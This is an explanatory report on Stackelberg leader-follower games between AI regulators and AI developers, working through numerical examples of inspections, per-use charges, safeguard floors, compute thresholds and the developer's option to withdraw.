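# Regulators as leaders, AI developers as followers: Stackelberg games and the limits of commitment

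## What a leader-follower game between a regulator and an AI developer is

A Stackelberg game is a model in which one player commits to a move, and a second player observes it and then does whatever suits it best. The model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists first used it for rival firms, but it also fits a government that makes rules for companies, including AI developers.

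Suppose a regulator publishes a rule requiring a chatbot developer to block at least a stated share of requests for help with fraud. The developer reads the rule, works out what the filters will cost, and sets its subscription price. It would charge $20 a month under a mild rule and $26 under a strict one, and many customers would leave at $26. If the regulator compared both rules at $20, it would overrate the strict one. It has to compare the mild rule at $20 with the strict rule at $26, because those are the prices the developer would charge.

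The regulator in this case is the *leader*, the player that moves first and is bound by its move. The developer is the *follower*, which observes the leader's move and then chooses. Its price is a *best response*, the choice that gives a player its highest payoff given what the other has done. The developer's payoff is profit, and the regulator's is some measure of public benefit. The regulator's rule is a *commitment* only if the regulator cannot or will not change it after the developer has acted. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of the leader's best move, given that the follower will best-respond, and the follower's response to it. *Backward induction* finds such an equilibrium by solving the game from its last move to its first, which here means working out the developer's price under each rule and then the regulator's best rule.

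The developer here runs a platform, selling access to its model both to direct users and to firms that build products on it. A government can constrain the developer in several ways. A compute rule attaches legal duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. A release rule sets the conditions a developer must meet to offer a model to the public, or the form the release may take. A licensing rule forbids a developer to train or sell certain models without a permit, which the regulator can refuse or withdraw.

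### From rival firms to governments

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set out the model in 1934, in a book published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). Both players were firms. He adapted Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which two firms make the same good, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) solves both versions, and putting a few numbers into its formulas shows how they differ.

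Suppose the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 minus the two firms' total output. If one firm produces *q*, the other's best response is (12 − *q*)/2. In Cournot's version, neither firm knows the other's output in advance. The only pair of outputs that are best responses to each other is 4 and 4, and each firm earns 16. In von Stackelberg's version, the first firm knows that the second will respond to any quantity *q* by producing (12 − *q*)/2. The margin on each unit is then also (12 − *q*)/2, so the leader's profit is *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is highest at *q* = 6. The follower produces 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

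The leader's output of 6 is not its best response to the follower's 3. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would prefer to cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. But if the follower expected that cut, it would produce more than 3 to begin with, and both firms would end up back at 4. The leader earns its extra profit only because it cannot change its output after the follower responds.

Von Stackelberg doubted that such a market would last. As Wako and Ohta recount in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, he thought that neither firm would accept the follower's smaller profit, so the follower would eventually try to become the leader. If both firms produce the leader's 6, the price drops to cost and neither earns anything. His last chapter discussed economic policy as a way to safeguard equilibrium, and the corporative markets of fascism. Hollard (2000), in *La théorie de Stackelberg*,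 reads him as concluding, with Italian texts and the Italian political system in mind, that certain institutions helped to hold the economy together. He thus saw the state as a remedy for unstable markets, but the leader in his model was still a firm.

Work in engineering and economic planning turned the leader from a firm into a government. Control theorists took up the concept in 1972 and 1973, and Basar and Olsder (1980) describe the leader as a player with enough power to enforce its strategy on the others, which sounds more like a state than a large manufacturer. *Multi-level programming and development policy*, a 1977 World Bank working paper by Candler and Norton, splits economic policy into two problems, forecasting how the economy will react and choosing among the possible results, and solves both together for a model of Mexican agriculture. In *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives*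 (Zheng, Basar and Cruz, 1984), the government is the leader in a water pollution problem. *Multi-objective Stackelberg Game Between a Regulating Authority and a Mining Company* (2013) models a government that wants both tax revenue and less environmental damage, and a gold-mining firm that adjusts to the taxes to maximise its profit. Mathematicians call all of these *bilevel problems*, meaning optimisation problems whose constraints include another player's optimisation.

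*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) applies the model to AI and lets either side lead. Developers lead in ordinary civilian uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators can hardly foresee where the technology is going. The regulator leads in medicine, finance, driving and military uses, and wherever a system passes some threshold of capability. Zhang and colleagues treat who leads as a choice about how to govern, which seems only half right. A government can let the developer lead by waiting, but to lead itself, it must also be able to keep its rule in place and enforce it.

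### Why being bound can pay

When neither player can commit to a move, the usual way to solve a game is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices such that neither player would gain by changing only its own. Cournot's 4 and 4 is an example. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) compares the two ideas with a small table of payoffs. The numbers below come from that paper, but the story about inspections is this report's own illustration. The regulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

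| | Developer builds safeguards | Developer skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Regulator does not inspect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The regulator's payoff rises by 2 if the developer adds safeguards and falls by 1 if the regulator inspects, whatever the developer does. Safeguards benefit the developer only if there is an inspection. An inspected product earns a certificate and sells well if it has safeguards, but never reaches the market if it lacks them. Without an inspection, buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, so the developer loses the money it spent on safeguards.

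Suppose neither side can bind itself. The regulator gets 1 more by not inspecting, whatever the developer does. The developer can see this, so it skips the safeguards, and both get 1. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose a statute requires the regulator to inspect. The developer then gets 1 if it builds the safeguards and 0 if it skips them, so it builds them, and the regulator gets 2. Losing the option not to inspect doubles the regulator's payoff and leaves the developer's unchanged.

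Merely announcing the inspection would not have had the same effect. Once the safeguards exist, the regulator would rather cancel the inspection and get a payoff of 3. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards. A threat or rule is called *credible* if the regulator would still want to carry it out when the time comes, and the bare promise to inspect is not credible. Something outside the payoff table has to hold the regulator to it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls starting from the idea that a player's hold over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself".

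The regulator can do better still if it can commit to inspecting with a certain probability, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. Suppose it inspects 51 of every 100 products, chosen at random, and the developer knows the rate but not which products will be inspected. Building safeguards earns the developer 0.51 on average and skipping them earns it 0.49, so it builds them. The regulator averages 2.49 because it avoids nearly half the inspections. This time the developer is worse off, since it would have had 1 without any commitment.

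*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a leader able to commit to probabilities does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, when its possible equilibrium payoffs are compared as a set. Committing to one fixed action can leave the leader worse off. Conitzer's example is rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces rock loses to paper. The regulatory counterpart would be an agency that can audit only one of a developer's two products and has to name it a year ahead, so the developer knows which product it can neglect.

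### What the model requires

The regulator's gain in the table depends on three conditions.

1. The follower sees the leader's move before it chooses. A developer that has to settle its design before it learns whether inspections will take place is back in the simultaneous game, however firmly the regulator has bound itself in private. With random inspections, the developer has to be able to observe the rate.
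2. The leader cannot revise the move. Conitzer describes the commitment that the model needs as absolute.
3. The follower cannot bind itself first. Suppose the developer ships a product that nobody can refit with safeguards before any rule exists. The regulator then faces only the right-hand column, where inspecting gets it 0 and not inspecting gets it 1. The developer collects 1 instead of the 0.51 it would earn under random inspection, which is a reason to hurry.

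A regulator that only partly meets the second condition, commitment, can do worse than one that cannot commit at all. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) examines leaders who can rule out some of their moves but not settle on a single one, roughly as a law might fix a fine at between 2 and 4 percent of revenue and leave the figure for later. If the possible ranges are separate intervals that together cover all the leader's moves, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs under full commitment and simultaneous play. Under more general arrangements, it may fall below even the lowest of the leader's simultaneous-move payoffs. Whether the model's advice is safe to follow therefore depends a good deal on how far real governments meet the second condition.

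### When the developer is indifferent

The definition of equilibrium must also cover ties. If the regulator inspects exactly half of all products, the developer earns 0.5 with or without safeguards. Both choices are best responses, but the regulator gets 2.5 if the developer builds the safeguards and 0.5 if it does not. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and in a *weak* one it breaks them against the leader, however strict the regulator's rule is.

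Most of the literature assumes a friendly follower, and Zhang and colleagues do so for AI developers. The assumption is partly for convenience, because against an unfriendly follower the regulator in the table has no best inspection rate. Inspecting 50.1 percent of products is better than inspecting 51 percent, and 50.01 percent is better still, but at 50 percent the payoff falls sharply. Salas gives another small problem with the same defect. A result of von Stengel and Zamir provides a better justification. For almost all payoffs in a table, a leader can get as close as it likes to the strong-equilibrium payoff even if ties go against it. For example, the regulator gets 2.499 by inspecting 50.1 percent of products.

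Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, accept that result but find that the recommended move may be unsafe even when the payoff is safe. They prove that for almost all payoffs the leader's best commitment is unique. It is either a fixed action to which the follower has a single best response, or a random one to which the follower has another, equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. A regulator that relies on random audits therefore risks the developer choosing that other response, a risk that a regulator with a flat requirement usually does not face.

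That wouldn't reassure me much about flat requirements, though, if the regulator can gradually raise the required number.

Bulinski and colleagues study games in which each player has a finite list of actions, but a legal minimum on safeguards can be set anywhere on a continuous scale. A regulator that keeps raising the minimum will eventually reach the level where the developer earns exactly as much by complying as by withdrawing the product. The regulator's own choice has then created a tie, and if the developer breaks it by withdrawing, the public loses the product entirely.

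Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties have much the same effect because the developer or the regulator may misjudge the developer's costs. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) has the leader plan for whichever of the follower's near-best responses is worst for the leader. Suppose that in the inspection table a response counts as near-best if it leaves the developer less than 0.1 worse off than its best response. At an inspection rate of 51 percent, skipping the safeguards leaves the developer only 0.02 worse off, so the regulator must allow for it, and its payoff could fall to 0.49. At 55 percent the difference reaches 0.1, so skipping no longer counts as near-best, and the regulator averages 2.45. That is 0.04 less than it would get at 51 percent if the developer complied, but it avoids the risk of losing 2. The same reasoning favours setting a minimum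 on safeguards somewhat below the level at which the developer would be indifferent between staying in the market and leaving.

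## Setting up the game: players, order of moves and payoffs

A regulator that wants to stop just short of driving a developer out of the market has to know where that point lies. The inspection table can't be used to find it, because its payoffs are invented. A modeller has to build the payoffs from prices, costs and harm, which takes six decisions: who leads, which instrument the regulator uses, what the developer controls, what each side knows, what the regulator values, and what the developer earns if it refuses to comply. A wrong choice on any of them can reverse which policy looks best in the model, as a small numerical example can show.

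### The running example

A single developer sells access to an AI model. At a price *p*, buyers take *q* = 1 − *p* units in total, from one unit if access is free to none at a price of 1. (The scale is arbitrary, and a unit might stand for a billion requests.) Each unit costs the developer 0.2 to serve and does 0.5 of harm to outsiders, such as people who receive fraudulent messages written with the model.

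The developer can reduce the harm by choosing a safeguard level *s* between 0 and 1. Safeguards remove that share of the harm and cost 0.2*s*², however many units the developer sells. Removing half the harm costs 0.05 and removing all of it costs 0.2. Buyers do not pay extra for safeguards, and a developer that stays out of the market earns 0. Its profit is therefore

(*p* − 0.2)(1 − *p*) − 0.2*s*².

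Without regulation, safeguards only add to the developer's costs, so it sets *s* = 0 and chooses the price that maximizes profit. Profit is the margin, *p* − 0.2, times the quantity, 1 − *p*. These two add up to 0.8 at any price, so their product is largest when both equal 0.4, which gives a price of 0.6 and a profit of 0.16.

Welfare is consumer benefit plus profit plus government revenue, minus harm to others. The keenest buyer would have paid 1 but pays 0.6, and the last buyer gains nothing, so the average gain is 0.2 per unit and consumer benefit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Profit is 0.16, government revenue is zero, and harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so welfare is 0.08 + 0.16 − 0.2 = 0.04.

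So the product is barely worth having. The last unit sold is worth 0.6 to its buyer but costs 0.2 to serve and does 0.5 of harm, so the developer sells too much even though it faces no competition. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes the usual point that a monopolist AI producer restricts output, which in that model slows the transition to AI. In this game the restriction also has a benefit, because unsold units do no harm.

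### Who moves first

The regulator leads in the running example. The main argument for that order is that a statute takes years to change, while a developer can change its price overnight.

Other models assign the roles of leader and follower differently. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI lab leads by committing to a release policy, and the followers are the software defenders and attackers who get access to the model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which a regulator decides each month, based on recent incidents, whether to order an audit, impose a fine or do nothing. This regulator is a follower, whatever its legal powers, because it acts in response to what has already happened.

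As in the inspection table, the order of moves can determine whether the product has any safeguards. If the developer ships first with *s* = 0 and nobody can add safeguards later, the regulator will allow the product, because welfare is 0.04 with it and 0 without it. A modeller who wrongly assumed that the regulator moves first would predict safeguards that the developer never builds.

In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated games in which the regulators moved first and games in which the model builder did. The builder trains a classifier, for example one that labels faces by gender. One regulator limits the gap between groups in the classifier's predictions. Another limits the privacy budget, which measures how much the model can reveal about any individual in its training data. Each regulator fines the builder in proportion to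 how far it exceeds the limit, and the builder minimises its model's error plus the fines. When the builder moved first, its models were 5 percentage points more accurate and answered 5 percentage points more of the queries. However, the gap between groups was 0.02 wider, and the privacy budget was higher by 4, a large increase. When the regulators announced limits without fines, the builder ended up breaking at least one limit in every game.

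Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should take the initiative. That seems right, but their result shows the value of moving first more than the value of commitment. The game repeats, and in one experiment the regulators recalculated their fines twice after seeing the builder exceed the limits, which a leader in von Stackelberg's sense could not do.

### Which instrument the regulator uses

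A per-use charge raises the developer's cost of each unit by a fixed amount. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses one such proposal, a "token tax" on the AI-generated text that developers sell to users. Tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to measure use. The practical argument for charges is that governments already know how to collect them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to existing systems for audits and enforcement, and adds that the revenue could pay for other oversight.

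The effect of a charge depends on what it is applied to. A charge on units sold is the same however dangerous the units are, so in the running example it leaves safeguards at zero. Only a charge on the remaining harm would give the developer a reason to build safeguards, and it requires someone to measure that harm. A flat annual fee is weaker still, since it affects neither price nor safeguards unless it is large enough to drive the developer out of the market. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), which defines welfare in much the same way as the running example, also favours a tax on each unit generated over a flat licence fee.

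A safeguard floor acts on *s* directly. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the maker of a general model and for a firm that adapts it, and the two then invest in turn. A floor is clearly attractive if the regulator wants safeguards, but the regulator must be able to tell a level of 0.5 from a level of 0.3.

Training computation is much easier to measure and tends to rise with a model's capabilities, which is the argument for compute thresholds. However, a threshold determines only who has a duty, not what the duty is. In a game with one developer, it only determines whether some other rule applies. The number of models above a threshold also changes over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations,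 and 81 will exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ in the US AI Diffusion Framework. A modeller who treats the number of regulated models as constant will underestimate the regulator's workload.

Release approval and licensing let the regulator act after training. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares rules aimed at three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Its example is a lender with an automated credit model. A rule about which data the lender may use is rigid, because the regulator writes it before anyone has seen the model. A rule based on actual defaults may punish the lender for a bad economy. Testing the trained model before the lender uses it avoids both problems and can prevent harm, although it may cost more than counting defaults.

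None of this shows up in a model without uncertainty. In the running example, a release test with a published pass mark of 0.5, a licence that requires 0.5 and a safeguard floor of 0.5 are all equivalent. To compare them, a modeller has to add something that the regulator learns during the game. The regulator also has to set the pass mark before training starts, because if it does so after seeing the finished model, the developer has moved first and become the leader.

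### What the developer controls

In the running example, the developer chooses its price, its safeguards and whether to sell at all. Zhang and colleagues give their firm a general "corporate strategy" that covers decisions from investment to deployment but does not include a price, and they do not solve a numerical case. Yaghini and colleagues let their builder choose only the model.

Leaving the developer's choice of price out of the game makes some instruments look useless. For example, a charge of 0.1 per unit would lead the developer to raise its price and sell less, which would reduce harm. If the price were fixed at 0.6, the developer would still sell 0.4 units, the charge would only move 0.04 from profit to government revenue, and welfare would remain 0.04.

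The effect of a safeguard floor on price also depends on whether the cost of safeguards rises with sales. In the running example it does not, so the floor gives the developer no reason to change its price. The chatbot developer that went from $20 to $26 a month must have had filters whose total cost rose with each subscriber. Real safeguards involve both kinds of cost, since a developer pays once to train a model to refuse but pays for a filter every time it checks a request.

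More recent models do include prices. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026), a provider charges two competing firms for adapting its model and for running it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest to what a regulator would need. A provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with several firms over access fees. The firms add their own safety training and decide how much to sell, and demand determines the price. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the provider's model or for the firms' finished products.

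The firms in Tsoy's model bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. They will therefore pay more for a safer model, so the provider may invest in safety even though it bears no liability. The running example instead assumes that buyers place no value on safeguards. This assumption fits fraud fairly well, since a fraudster has no reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help. It is wrong for the travel agency, and a regulator that relied on it there would take credit for safeguards that the market would have supplied anyway.

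Some developers say they care about more than profit. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A developer that gave any weight to harm would choose some safeguards even without a rule. It is hard to tell from a charter how much weight a developer gives to harm, so the cautious assumption is that it gives none.

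### What each side knows

Both players in the running example know every number, and the regulator can see the safeguard level and enforce any rule. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, through audits with large enough fines.

Yaghini and colleagues assume, more realistically, that regulators do not know how much accuracy the builder would give up to avoid a fine. The regulators estimate this by training models on their own data. The estimate need not be exact, because they can raise the fines if the builder still breaks the limits. A regulator that has to commit to one rule cannot correct its mistake this way. Suppose it believes that safeguards cost 0.1*s*² when they cost 0.2*s*². It would expect the developer to make a profit of 0.06 with full safeguards, but the developer would actually lose 0.04.

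### What the regulator values

Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that a regulator wants both to reduce risk and to encourage innovation, but the regulator in their equations only minimises risk. Qian and colleagues judge policies mainly by consumer benefit and do not count harm to others. Tsoy's main measure is consumer benefit plus profit. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which he takes up in an appendix.

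These differences are large enough to change which outcome the regulator prefers. The table applies each aim to the running example, with no safeguards, in three situations: the developer charges its unregulated price, the regulator forces the price down to the serving cost of 0.2, and there is no product.

| What the regulator counts | Price 0.6 | Price 0.2 | No product | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
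| Harm only (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | No product |
| Consumer benefit only | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 | Price 0.2 |
| Consumer benefit plus profit | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0 | Price 0.2 |
| Welfare, including harm | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0 | Price 0.6 |

A regulator that counts only harm would ban the product, while one that ignores harm would double sales and leave the public worse off than if the product did not exist. The full measure is the most defensible of the four, though it treats a dollar lost by a fraud victim the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder, which not everyone would accept.

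### What the developer earns if it refuses

The developer complies only if complying earns it at least as much as its best alternative, which is worth 0 in the running example. This condition is the participation constraint.

A modeller who ignores the developer's option to withdraw can recommend a rule that eliminates the market. Suppose the regulator requires *s* = 1. The safeguards cost 0.2 and the developer earns only 0.16 before paying for them, so it withdraws and buyers get nothing. A model that assumes the developer stays would instead predict that it still sells 0.4 units, buyers still gain 0.08 and harm disappears. If the developer could earn 0.1 by moving its capacity to another country, it would leave as soon as safeguards cost more than 0.06.

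Zhang and colleagues do not let their firm opt out. Yaghini and colleagues warn that heavy fines may discourage builders from participating, but their builder always releases some model, so the simulation cannot show when it would quit. In Tsoy's model, a firm that doesn't use AI returns to its old production costs, and a strict enough minimum can push the provider out of the market. But most of his results cover cases in which AI is profitable for everyone involved.

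### Which numbers could come from data

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a model of competition in AI services, links each of its parameters to something a regulator could measure or audit, but warns that its figures for individual firms are not structural estimates. The running example's numbers are also illustrative, and some would be much easier than others to replace with real ones.

Demand is the most promising quantity to estimate. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach many AI models. They estimated that a 1 percent price rise reduces use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. In the running example, the reduction is 1.5 percent at a price of 0.6. Their best evidence comes from daily price differences between companies that host the same model,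 and they say they cannot fully separate price's effect on demand from demand's effect on price.

The estimate is also less useful to a regulator interested in the largest developers, because it probably reflects mostly open models. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charge almost identical prices for closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, and that these prices rarely change. The estimate also looks too low to explain a single seller's price. If a 1 percent price rise reduced the seller's sales by only 1.1 percent, its most profitable price would be eleven times its serving cost. Buyers presumably respond more to a price change over a year than over a day. A regulator could ask a developer for the results of its own pricing experiments, which would be better evidence than anything public.

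Company accounts give a rough ceiling on serving costs. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or 48 percent of its $11.6 billion revenue. Based on figures from the investment-research site Sacra, the share was about 58 percent in the third quarter, though Sacra notes that this spending covers more than serving customers. In the running example, serving costs are a third of revenue (0.2 out of 0.6), which is below both figures and so at least possible.

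Its profits are less realistic. The developer keeps two thirds of its revenue, whereas Tully puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 10 percent for the first half of 2026. Much of the gap arises because the running example leaves out training and staff costs. Leaving them out is reasonable when considering whether a developer will withdraw a model it has already trained, since withdrawing it would not recover that money. But when considering whether the developer will train the next one, the example greatly overstates its ability to absorb a costly rule.

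The cost of safeguards is partly a guess, because a developer knows what it spends but nobody knows what share of the harm that spending prevents. The squared term conveniently makes each further improvement more expensive than the last, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* uses squared costs too. Tsoy instead borrows from research on how models improve with more data. In his version, the accident rate falls as safety data accumulate but never reaches its minimum, so removing the last of the avoidable harm would take unlimited spending. If he is right, the running example understates the cost of very strict floors.

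The harm of 0.5 per unit is a guess. Records of fraud losses would help, but someone would still have to estimate how much of the fraud would have happened without the model. The value of the developer's best alternative is almost as uncertain. It depends on what the developer could earn in other countries or from other products. The developer knows most about this, but has a strong incentive to exaggerate it to a regulator.

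## Working out the developer's response: price, safeguards and release

To compare rules, the regulator needs to know the developer's best response to each one. In the running example, this takes little more than school algebra. A charge on each use changes the developer's price, while a safeguard floor doesn't affect the price until it is high enough that the developer takes the product off the market.

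### A charge on each use

Under a charge of *t* per unit, each unit costs the developer 0.2 + *t*. Without safeguards, its profit is

(*p* − 0.2 − *t*)(1 − *p*).

The margin and the quantity now add up to 0.8 − *t*, and profit is again highest when the two are equal. Each is then 0.4 − *t*/2, which makes the price (1.2 + *t*)/2. A charge of 0.1 raises the price from 0.60 to 0.65 and cuts sales from 0.40 to 0.35. The price rises by half of the charge, a share economists call the *pass-through*.

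With a pass-through of one half, the developer still loses about twice as much as consumers. Profit falls by 0.0375 and consumer benefit by about 0.019, while the government collects 0.035. The developer recovers half of the charge from every buyer who stays, but the higher price drives other buyers away, so its loss alone exceeds the government's gain.

Now suppose the regulator charges for the harm left after safeguards, 0.5(1 − *s*) per unit, so safeguards save the developer money on every sale. If the developer still sold 0.4 units, it would choose *s* = 0.5. But the charge also leads it to raise its price to 0.78, which cuts sales to 0.22. With fewer units to save money on, it chooses only *s* = 0.27. Harm still falls by 60 percent, more because of lower sales than because of safeguards.

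### Why pass-through is not always half

The figure of one half comes from assuming that demand is a straight line. Suppose instead that a 1 percent price rise always reduces use by 1.5 percent. With a serving cost of 0.2, the best price is still 0.6, so the regulator would see the same price and the same sensitivity to small price changes as in the running example. But the best price is now always three times the unit cost, so a charge of 0.1 would raise it by 0.3, to 0.9, and cut sales to 0.22. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would have to know how buyers react to prices well above any the developer has charged.

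How much of a charge reaches buyers also depends on a developer's rivals. If two developers with the same costs each choose how much to sell, as in Cournot's model, and demand is linear, a charge on both raises the market price by two thirds of the charge. With nine developers, all charged, the price rises by nine tenths of it. If there are two and only one pays, the price rises by a third of the charge, because the other developer sells more.

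*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) comes closer to a real market by modeling competing providers. Providers lead by setting prices, and users follow by dividing their requests among providers according to price, speed and perceived quality. The fitted model explains about 90 percent of the variation in traffic on OpenRouter. A regulator would need to adapt the model before using it, because it finds one provider's best price while holding rivals' prices fixed, and it calculates profit as price times quantity, without serving costs. A charge on the whole industry would change every provider's costs and prices at once.

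The running example also treats a unit of use as fixed, but people who pay by the token can change how much computation a request uses. In Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu's *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026), a provider sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. The user then keeps the default, picks another amount or leaves. A user who picks the amount adds reasoning until the gain in accuracy from one more token is worth less than its price plus the cost of waiting for it. Each doubling of that combined cost reduces the chosen amount by the same number of tokens. The provider's default changes the outcome only if users value the convenience of keeping it.

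That model has no regulator, but a charge per token would appear in it as a higher cost for the provider. If the provider raised its price in response, some users would send as many requests as before but buy less reasoning for each, making the answers less accurate. A regulator that counted only requests would miss that loss of accuracy.

A developer that knows its buyers well may set different prices for different buyers. If it could set each buyer's price at exactly what a unit is worth to that buyer, it would sell to everyone who values a unit above 0.2, or 0.8 units in all. A charge of 0.1 would end sales to those who value a unit between 0.2 and 0.3, and leave the price unchanged for the remaining buyers.

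*Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, models personalized pricing by competing firms, with a regulator that moves first. The regulator can limit the prices firms may set, change the penalty they expect for breaking a rule, or use transparency rules to change what enforcers know. Better information about buyers helps a monopolist extract more money from them, but it can make rivals compete harder for the customers most likely to switch. A limit on personalized pricing could therefore protect buyers where there is only one developer but cost them money where several compete.

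### A safeguard floor

A floor of *s* lowers the developer's profit by 0.2*s*² at every price, so its best price is still 0.6. The developer earns 0.16 before safeguards, which covers the cost of safeguards until *s* reaches about 0.89. At a floor of 0.88, it sells 0.4 units and earns 0.005. At 0.90, it would lose 0.002, so it withholds the product.

A profit-maximising developer would not raise its price to cover the fixed cost of complying with the floor. If it could have earned more by charging 0.65, it would have done so before the floor existed. A fixed cost can still raise prices indirectly, for instance by driving a rival out of the market, and some firms set prices by adding a markup to average cost, whether or not that maximises profit.

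The result changes if safeguards cost money on every request, as a filter does. Suppose they cost 0.5*s*² per unit sold. If the developer sells 0.4 units, the total cost is the same as before.

| Floor | Price, fixed cost | Profit, fixed cost | Price, per-unit cost | Profit, per-unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.110 | 0.66 | 0.114 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.032 | 0.76 | 0.058 |
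| 0.9 | withheld | 0 | 0.80 | 0.039 |
| 1 | withheld | 0 | 0.85 | 0.023 |

With per-unit costs the developer never withdraws, even when the law requires it to prevent all the harm. Instead, it raises its price, which reduces sales and so avoids some of the cost. Fixed costs affect whether it releases the product at all, because it can avoid them only by not releasing it. A regulator worried about losing a useful product should therefore ask how much of the compliance cost grows with sales, as well as how large the total is.

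The developer's decision to release also depends on when it pays for the safeguards. Once it has built them, it can't recover the money by withholding the product, so it will release at any price above its serving cost. A floor can stop a release only if the developer knows about it before spending the money.

Charges and safeguard floors both reduce the developer's profit. Under a charge of 0.1, the developer earns 0.1225 before paying for safeguards, so the strictest floor it will accept drops from 0.89 to 0.78. If one agency sets the charge and another sets the floor without consulting each other, the developer could decide not to release the product, even if it would have accepted either rule alone.

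Getting a release approved in practice is slower and less certain than meeting a floor. If approval takes up a quarter of the time in which the developer can sell the model, profit before safeguards falls from 0.16 to 0.12 and the strictest acceptable floor drops to 0.77. The price stays at 0.6. Uncertainty about approval has a similar effect. A developer that must reach *s* = 0.8 has to spend 0.128 before it applies, and approval is worth 0.16, so it will apply only if it expects at least an 80 percent chance of approval.

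### A compute threshold

A compute threshold affects an earlier choice, the size of the model. Let *x* be the computation that a developer uses in training, as a multiple of the threshold, so that legal duties begin just above *x* = 1. Suppose that its profit is

2*A*√*x* − *x*.

The first term is revenue, which grows more and more slowly as the model gets larger, and the second is the cost of computation. *A* is higher for a developer that can earn more from a model of a given size, perhaps because it has more customers. Without a rule, one more unit of computation brings in *A*/√*x* and costs 1, so the developer stops at *x* = *A*², where its profit is also *A*².

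Suppose that crossing the threshold costs a fixed sum *K* for tests, documents and reports. A developer with *A* above 1 can cross it, train the model it wanted and earn *A*² − *K*, or stop exactly at the threshold and earn 2*A* − 1. Before subtracting *K*, crossing earns *A*² − (2*A* − 1) = (*A* − 1)² more than stopping, so the developer stops at the threshold when *K* exceeds (*A* − 1)².

If *K* is 0.25, a quarter of the computing cost of a training run at the threshold, every developer with *A* between 1 and 1.5 stops exactly at the threshold. These developers wanted to train models between 1 and 2.25 times the threshold, and now nobody trains a model in that range. Economists call this *bunching*. A developer that wanted 2.2 times the threshold cuts its model by more than half, while one that wanted 2.3 times crosses and trains the whole model, because *K* does not grow with the distance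 past the threshold.

Even a small cost causes some bunching at the threshold. If *K* is 0.01, every developer that wanted to exceed the threshold by a factor of up to 1.21 stops at the threshold instead. A developer that wanted only slightly more than the threshold gives up almost no profit by stopping, so modest paperwork is enough to deter it from going over.

The pattern changes if the duties have no fixed cost but instead cost 0.25 for each unit of computation above the threshold. Developers that wanted up to 1.56 times the threshold still bunch there, but those that wanted more train with 36 percent less computation than they wanted. Unlike a fixed cost, a cost per unit affects how far a developer goes past the threshold as well as whether it crosses.

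Bunching need not last. Suppose the computation a developer wants doubles every year and has just reached the threshold. If *K* is 0.25, the developer will stay at the threshold for about 14 months and then jump to 2.25. The duties don't apply to its model during those months, so the regulator has delayed a larger model but gained no safeguards on the smaller one.

### Charging two groups of customers

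A platform can respond to a limit on one price by changing another. Suppose shops pay the developer 0.1 each time its chatbot handles a request that might lead to a sale. A unit costs 0.2 to serve but brings in 0.1 from the shops, so the developer sets the users' price as if a unit cost 0.1, and charges 0.55. If the regulator caps the shops' fee at 0.04, the net cost rises to 0.16 and the users' price to 0.58. The developer passes half of the lost fee on to users, just as it would pass on half of a charge.

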